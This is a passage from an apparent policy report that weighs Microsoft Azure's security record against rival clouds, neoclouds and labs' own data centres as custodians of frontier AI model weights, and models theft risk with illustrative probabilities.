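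Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff remotely restart the machine, change how it starts up and replace its firmware. The controller works independently of the server's operating system, so an intruder who reaches it can bypass much of the security in the layers above it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, lists the management network that connects these controllers as a route for stolen weights, alongside the main network and covert channels. A cap on data leaving through the main network would not stop weights from leaving through an unmonitored management network.

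Cloud companies copy popular models to many regions to shorten delays and meet local data rules, and a thief needs only the worst-defended copy. Microsoft also links data centres with dedicated fibre so that several sites can train one model together, according to Guo and Tomlinson. The SL5 draft forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves in different buildings. It acknowledges that this may make training across several sites infeasible, and asks for ideas for avoiding this.

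Microsoft's reform could meet some of the SL5 requirements but not others:

| Requirement | Present commercial practice | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Strong logins, few administrators, approval by two people | Microsoft is already tightening logins and administrator rights | Continued improvement |
| Complete records of who read the weights | Logging varies between services | Continued improvement |
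| Only tested, signed software near the weights | Many teams release frequent updates | Dedicated clusters with slower updates |
| A hardware cap on outgoing data | Public services send out heavy traffic | Dedicated clusters, each serving fewer users |
| No outside network or remote administration | Both are basic to the service | A separate facility |
| Shielded rooms and escorted visitors | Buildings serve many customers | A separate facility |
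| Chips that resist a state's physical attack | Manufacturers exclude such attacks from their guarantees | New hardware |

The measures in the first four rows would be worth adopting even if Microsoft never built a special site. They would help most against the kind of intrusion it has suffered, through keys, accounts and permissions. Applying them to every frontier model might bring those models to SL3 and part of the way to SL4.

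The labs are some distance from SL5 too. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below SL3. The ratings deserve some caution because they come from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. If they are accurate, a state could still get in through the lab even if Azure were perfectly secure.

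A cloud company could also divide its models by value, keeping an unreleased research model at a secure site and older ones in the ordinary cloud. This would avoid slowing the public service. But it protects only models with no copy elsewhere, so the benefit would end when the lab released the same weights to its commercial regions.

### Microsoft's clouds for classified work

Microsoft has some experience of running models in isolation. It operates separate versions of Azure for information that the US government classifies as secret or top secret. In May 2024 it said it had put a GPT-4 model on a cloud cut off from the internet, for use by US intelligence agencies. About 10,000 people could in principle use it. The model was static, so it could read the files they supplied but did not learn from them.

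That deployment is good evidence that Microsoft can serve a large model without a live internet connection, and that some customers will accept the inconvenience. It met two of RAND's conditions: limited connectivity and a model that stays fixed. It is weak evidence that the same approach would work at a larger scale, because GPT-4 is several generations old and a service for 10,000 cleared officials is much smaller than one for the public.

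It is also not evidence for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build their full standard on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information, and to add protections such as the hardware cap on outgoing data and the tamper-resistant AI chips. A classified cloud exists mainly to protect the government's documents, so its operator may do that very well without having planned for someone trying to steal the model.

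The isolated copy in the classified cloud also did not make GPT-4's weights any safer, because Microsoft was serving the same model from its commercial cloud. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the weights could attack the commercial cloud instead.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI models now find software flaws fast enough to change the contest between Microsoft and its attackers. Microsoft fixed 974 flaws in its record September update, and attackers can no longer use them against updated systems.

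Microsoft has an advantage here because it has the source code, can search a program before releasing it, and can repair its own cloud without waiting for customers to install anything. But checking a reported bug takes longer than finding one. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, notes that when Anthropic introduced its Mythos Preview model in April, professional contractors were validating every bug report the model produced.

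Attackers gain from the same tools. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. They expect AI to speed up attacks on undisclosed flaws and to make attacks cheaper. Each published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then target anyone who hasn't updated.

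Nevo warns that AI will make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. RAND defined its levels by what each class of attacker could do in 2024. A criminal group with a strong model might now carry out operations that once required a state, so defences that reached SL3 two years ago may no longer stop the same attackers.

Whether Microsoft or a state gains more from tools that find software flaws depends partly on how much software there is to search. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 undiscovered flaws that could each open a way to the weights. Microsoft's tools find 95% of them in time, and a state's tools independently find 10%. Each flaw then has a 0.5% chance of being known only to the state, and the chance that the state has at least one is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or more than 99%. At a small site with ten such flaws, the chance would be about 5%. These numbers are invented, and the two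 sides' tools would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. But the example shows why RAND and the SL5 Task Force both want so little software near the weights.

Fixed software is more defensible at an isolated site, even when AI is finding so many flaws, because most flaws are useless to an attacker who can't send anything to the program that contains them. The exceptions are the checkers and the software that processes users' requests, which have to accept input from outside. Formal proofs would be most valuable for these programs, and the operator would still need a safe way to bring in urgent repairs for them.

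### What the US government requires and offers

No federal rule in force in late 2026 appears to require an AI company or its cloud provider to protect weights to a particular security level. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published on 30 November, urges the federal government to treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and not "a private business decision". That recommendation suggests the government had not yet done so.

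The main federal project is to write technical standards for high-security AI data centres, which the administration's AI Action Plan calls for. NIST held its July workshop as part of that effort. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the NIST draft as carrying out that part of the plan. Public comments closed on 25 September. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but it could later carry more force if federal agencies wrote its recommendations into their contracts, which would matter to a supplier as large as Microsoft.

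The government's September advisory on distillation describes the Chinese companies' methods and recommends countermeasures. These countermeasures address theft through a model's answers, so they would not have stopped either of the state groups that broke into Microsoft.

Thiergart and colleagues identify help that only a government can give. The National Security Agency certifies network encryption devices to a higher standard than private companies can normally buy, but only the government and its contractors can get them. A programme for trusted chip suppliers is restricted in the same way. A lab might also need classified contracts or new legislation before it could vet its staff against intelligence records.

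ARI wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with more information sharing and more research on securing it. IAPS recommends a security standard for AI data centres. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) supports treating frontier training sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because of the value concentrated in them. Without a requirement or a subsidy, a company that built an SL5 site would have to bear the cost and accept slower service, while competitors could keep serving similar models from ordinary clouds.

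## Is Microsoft a weaker custodian than the alternatives?

An American government review found that in 2023 Microsoft guarded its login systems less well than its main rivals did. Microsoft may have caught up since, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison. None of the big cloud companies publishes enough to be ranked on how well it protects model weights. Smaller AI clouds probably offer less protection than Microsoft. A lab that builds its own data centres no longer has to trust a cloud provider, but it still faces the same state attackers.

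### What the Review Board found at other clouds

For its review of the Storm-0558 breach, the Cyber Safety Review Board asked all the major American cloud companies how they protect keys and logins. Microsoft used bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, as cash does. Its systems checked the signature on a token but not whether Microsoft had ever issued it. The other companies described designs that would have made a stolen key less useful:

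| Company | Practice at the time of the review | Likely effect on a thief with a signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | One key signed tokens for all consumer accounts | Could forge a login for any of them, and for business mail too because of a software flaw |
| Google | Relies where possible on tokens recorded in a database when issued, and replaces keys automatically where it can | A forged token would have no record, so Google's systems would reject it |
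| Amazon | Gives each user or role separate keys, and each signature authorises one specific action | Could act only as the user or role whose key was stolen |
| Oracle | Each customer has its own key pair, which signs every request | Could reach one customer |

The Board recommended eight such practices and found each in use at one or more major providers. It judged that any of the eight would have helped prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion. It did not find that any one company used them all.

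The Board's central finding was that every other major provider had worked to address key theft in the design of its systems, and that Microsoft had not made this enough of a priority. That finding is hard to dismiss, even though the comparison probably makes Microsoft's rivals look better than they are. The rivals briefed the Board on their own designs, while Microsoft had to explain a failure under months of questioning.

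The comparison is also out of date. Microsoft has since adopted several of the eight practices, including automatic key replacement and isolated key storage. The Board wanted CISA to check every year which practices each provider had adopted and publish the results. A lab choosing a cloud today would learn more from such a list than from the 2024 review.

### Google's rebuilding after 2009

Google redesigned its systems after losing secrets to Chinese hackers. Kent Walker (2022), its president of global affairs, said that attackers stole Google's intellectual property in Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign. He explained that Google had strong defenses around its network, but an intruder who got past them had wide access inside.

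Google responded with BeyondCorp, a project that moved access controls from the edge of the network to individual users and data. Google no longer trusts anyone just for being on the office network. This would have hindered the method Storm-0558 apparently used at Microsoft in 2021, when it logged in to the corporate network as an engineer and looked around. Google also set up Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' software.

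Google's history helps both Microsoft's defenders and its critics. A state stole from Google, and a government board now measures other companies against it, so Microsoft could recover too, though Google had about 14 years to improve and Microsoft's reform is three years old. But Microsoft had the same warning. The Board reports that industry researchers link Storm-0558 both to Aurora and to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA, in which hackers took the secret keys behind login codes that tens of millions of people used. Microsoft's rivals rebuilt their login systems after such attacks, while Microsoft still had a 2016 key in service in 2023.

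The redesign does not stop employees from taking files they need for their work. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. An engineer with permission to read model weights could have tried the same thing, though the charges did not concern weights.

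### Amazon's machines without administrator access

Amazon's most distinctive protection is against its own staff. On an ordinary cloud server, an administrator may be able to log in and read the memory of customers' programs. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says its Nitro servers give no one a way to do this. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data.

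AWSInsider (2024) quotes Amazon as saying that the same protection also applies to data customers send to AI chips, both Nvidia's and Amazon's own. Such data includes a lab's weights when the lab loads them onto a rented machine.

Amazon has also opened the design to some outside review. In a conference presentation, AWS (2026) lists a public description of the design from 2022, a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group that supported Amazon's claims, and a commitment in its terms of service. Microsoft sells confidential machines with a similar purpose, but they are optional, whereas Amazon applies its restriction to all Nitro machines.

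This would help against a bribed administrator or a hacker with a stolen administrator login, because neither would have a command that reads the weights. It would not protect a lab from Amazon itself, which writes the software that enforces the restriction. It also would not stop someone who gets in through the customer's own systems. In 2019 a former Amazon engineer exploited a badly configured firewall to take personal data on about 100 million Americans that the bank Capital One had stored on Amazon's cloud.

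Researchers have found serious flaws in Amazon's and Google's clouds as well. In 2022 the security company Orca disclosed a flaw in AWS Glue, an Amazon data-processing service, that could have given an attacker access to other customers' data. In 2024 another security company, Tenable, described how an attacker could have used a malicious software package to run code on Google's cloud servers. These cases can't establish which company has the most flaws, because researchers don't search every cloud equally hard.

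### Smaller clouds and a lab's own buildings

Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates AI clouds, conclude in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that most of the smaller AI clouds have poor security. Their subjects include container escapes, in which a program breaks out of the compartment meant to separate it from other customers' programs.

The research company Omdia also found that 43% of neoclouds are looking for network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps, and that over a third minimise their liability in contracts, as reported by BizTechReports (2026). The staffing gaps may partly reflect fast growth. The liability terms matter less for weights than for most data, since no payment would bring back a stolen model, but they give a company less reason to spend money preventing a breach.

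The Fireworks breaches in October 2026 show how far the damage can spread. According to Claims Journal, a person familiar with the second breach said it involved tens of thousands of files. Greig reports that the software company Notion, a Fireworks customer, announced that some of its own customers were affected. Those people may never have heard of Fireworks or the cloud provider where the second breach began. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026) lists a breach at another AI cloud company, Lightning AI, in the same period.

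A lab that left Azure for a typical neocloud because of the two state breaches would probably make its weights easier to steal. Some small providers may still be at least as secure as Microsoft. A neocloud that serves a few large customers has less software to defend and doesn't host diplomats' email, which attracts spies.

A lab that runs its own data centre chooses the staff, the locks and the software, and no outside administrator can reach the machines. But it gives up the experience of a company that has run data centres for decades. The labs' present security gives little reason to expect them to do better than a hyperscaler. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that neither fully meets RAND's SL3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

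Anthropic disputes the assessments behind that report, objecting, according to Faisal, that RAND made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic said that state attackers who use new chains of zero-day flaws were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer was secure enough against them.

A new building designed for security from the start could be much better than this. Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow research. A lab that owns its building can make these choices, but it still has to accept that research may slow.

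### The case that the record lowers confidence

Google has argued most openly that buyers should hold Microsoft's record against it. Two of its security executives, Manfra and Snyder (2024), pointed out in *CSRB report highlights the need for new approaches* that American procurement officials already consider whether a supplier has delivered on time and within budget. They wanted officials to consider past security failures too, and governments to stop depending on one vendor for operating systems, email and security tools. Google stood to gain, and the same post offered public bodies favourable prices for switching to its office software.

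The argument does not depend on Google, though. The Review Board, which had no commercial interest, found that Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors and that a customer had discovered the breach before Microsoft did. Microsoft failed to retire a signing key, and it may also overlook an account that can read weights. Researchers kept finding serious flaws after the reform began, including the actor token flaw, which could have given an attacker access to nearly every tenant.

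Microsoft's openness about breaches is another concern. In September 2024, Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at SentinelOne, complained that Microsoft had not published a detailed technical account of the Russian breach and had been quietly telling customers throughout the year that their information was stolen. He praised Microsoft's organisational changes but told TechTarget that there were no practical, technical or transparency improvements yet. SentinelOne competes with Microsoft in security software, and Microsoft has published much more about its reform since then. The complaint still matters because an AI lab may depend on Microsoft to tell it that its weights have been stolen.

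Microsoft has also let a security reform fade before. In a 2002 memo, Bill Gates told all staff to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The Board concluded that the company had drifted away from this. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, called the Secure Future Initiative essentially a second version of Gates's memo. Ellis meant this as praise, but the decline of the first effort is a reason to question whether the new one will last.

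### The case that the record raises confidence

Microsoft's leaders told Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, that their overhaul of the company's security culture was producing results. They have an interest in this conclusion too, but some outsiders were also favourable. Ellis saw "smart and substantive initial progress" in the first report, and the security analyst Kevin Beaumont called it a good start. Rob Joyce, who sat on the Review Board, has credited Microsoft with significant work on its old technology.

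The size of the security reform counts in Microsoft's favor, since few companies could assign the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to security. So do the measured results, such as near-complete use of phishing-resistant logins. Microsoft's security staff have also fought Russian intelligence inside their own network, and exercises can't fully replace that experience. But staff learn less from an intrusion when the logs are missing, as they were for the stolen key, because they can't tell how the attackers succeeded.

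Public scrutiny may be Microsoft's best advantage over its rivals. A government board questioned it for months, Congress held a hearing, and researchers and journalists have examined it closely ever since. No comparable public inquiry into Amazon's or Google's cloud appears to exist, so some of Microsoft's bad reputation may come from closer scrutiny. Walker recalled that other companies hit in Operation Aurora either hadn't discovered the attacks or hadn't wanted to disclose them. A clean public record can therefore mean that a company has good security, failed to detect breaches, or didn't disclose them.

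These supporters were judging Microsoft's progress, and none claimed that it guards weights better than Google or Amazon does. The reform also has a new leader. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface* reports that Hayete Gallot has replaced Charlie Bell as head of Microsoft's security organisation, and that Bell has moved to a job in engineering quality. The change could bring clearer accountability or a loss of momentum, but it is too little evidence for either.

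### The case that the record reveals little

Others doubt that any commercial cloud or lab could keep out a leading state. Rosen's remarks about OpenAI and Anthropic suggest the same, as does Anthropic's admission that no frontier developer is secure enough. Comer and Young reached a similar conclusion about data centres in general, arguing that adding controls to a general-purpose system provides only limited protection. None of them was writing specifically about Microsoft's record, but if they are right, a top-priority state operation would probably succeed against Azure or any of its rivals, so it matters little which is somewhat more secure.

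This argument is persuasive for SL5, the level meant to stop such operations, but less so for SL4, which is meant to stop more common state operations. A leading state can mount many of those a year and will not put its best people on each one. Strong authentication, short-lived keys and quick detection could defeat many of them. Both breaches of Microsoft fall at or below SL4, so its record is relevant to a large share of the attacks a custodian will face.

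### Putting numbers on the disagreement

A calculation with invented numbers can show where these views differ. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that Microsoft's security is strong, meaning good enough to stop most ordinary state operations. They then learn of the two breaches. If such breaches are four times as likely at a company with weak security as at one with strong security, the odds that Microsoft's security is strong become one to four, and confidence falls to 20%.

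Microsoft's defenders would object that states attack it unusually often because so many governments use its products. Suppose that over some period a typical company would have an 80% chance of such a breach if its security were weak and a 20% chance if it were strong, which gives the ratio of four. Suppose also that Microsoft faces three times as many attempts. Its chance of a breach is then 1 − 0.2^3, or about 99%, with weak security and 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%, with strong security. The ratio drops to about two, and confidence falls only to 33%, because a breach is weaker evidence of poor security at a company that is attacked more often.

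The reform pushes the other way. If what Microsoft has achieved is 1.5 times likelier under strong security than under weak security, the odds improve from one to two to 1.5 to two, and confidence recovers to 43%. Other ratios give these results:

| How much likelier the breaches are under weak security | Reform ignored | Reform 1.5 times likelier under strong security | Reform 3 times likelier under strong security |
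|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% | 27% | 43% |
| 2 times | 33% | 43% | 60% |
| Equally likely | 50% | 60% | 75% |

Microsoft's critics and defenders disagree mainly about the breach ratio. Someone who puts it at four needs very strong evidence from the reform to get back to even odds, much stronger than someone who puts it at two. Microsoft's exposure explains why states tried to break in so often, but not why a key due to retire in 2021 still worked in 2023. That failure supports a ratio closer to four, at least for Microsoft's security at the time.

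The reform ratio is probably modest. A company with weak security would also have announced a large programme after such public criticism, so the announcement is almost no evidence of better security. Measured results are stronger evidence, although Microsoft chose the measures. If the flaws that researchers found later are 1.5 times as likely under weak security as under strong security, they cancel the effect of the reform evidence and bring the 43% back to 33%.

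For a top-priority state operation, the starting odds matter more than either ratio. Someone who gives any commercial cloud only a 2% chance of resisting such an operation would lower that to 0.5% with a breach ratio of four, or to 1.5% with a breach ratio of two and a reform ratio of 1.5. Neither change would affect their plans much, so people who have SL5 in mind can find the argument about Microsoft's record irrelevant.

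### What happens when several companies hold the same model

Labs increasingly place the same model with several custodians. If three companies hold it and each has an independent 5% chance per year (again an invented figure) of losing it to a state, the chance that at least one loses it in a given year is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. Over five years, the chance is about 54%, compared with 23% for a single custodian.

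Even if Microsoft's security were perfect, the other two would still leave a yearly risk of nearly 10%. A lab that added Google as a second host because it worried about Microsoft's record would increase its total risk, however good Google's defences were, unless it removed the copy from Azure. Manfra and Snyder's advice to use several vendors makes sense for government documents, because each vendor then holds only part of what a spy wants, but every custodian of a model holds a complete copy of the weights.

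The risks may not be independent, which can raise or lower the total. The custodians share some weaknesses because they buy chips from the same few manufacturers, run some of the same software and rely on the same kinds of encryption. In December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened cryptographic systems, as Faisal reports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among eight companies that urged a faster move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. A spy with one of the undisclosed discoveries might be able to use it against all three companies' clouds.

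If each custodian's risk stays at 5% but two percentage points of it come from a shared weakness, the yearly chance of at least one theft falls from 14% to about 11%, because thefts at different custodians would more often happen in the same year. This is only slightly reassuring, since the shared weakness could expose every model on all three clouds at once, and a lab couldn't escape it by changing provider.

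Other links make a theft more likely. A password stolen from one of the lab's engineers might work at all three companies. An intruder at one custodian may find a way into another, as in the second Fireworks breach, when the hackers reached the company's machines through the cloud provider hosting them. A state that fails at the best-defended cloud can use what it learned about the lab's software to attack the next one. In these cases, each additional host raises the risk at the others, so the real total could be higher than 14%.
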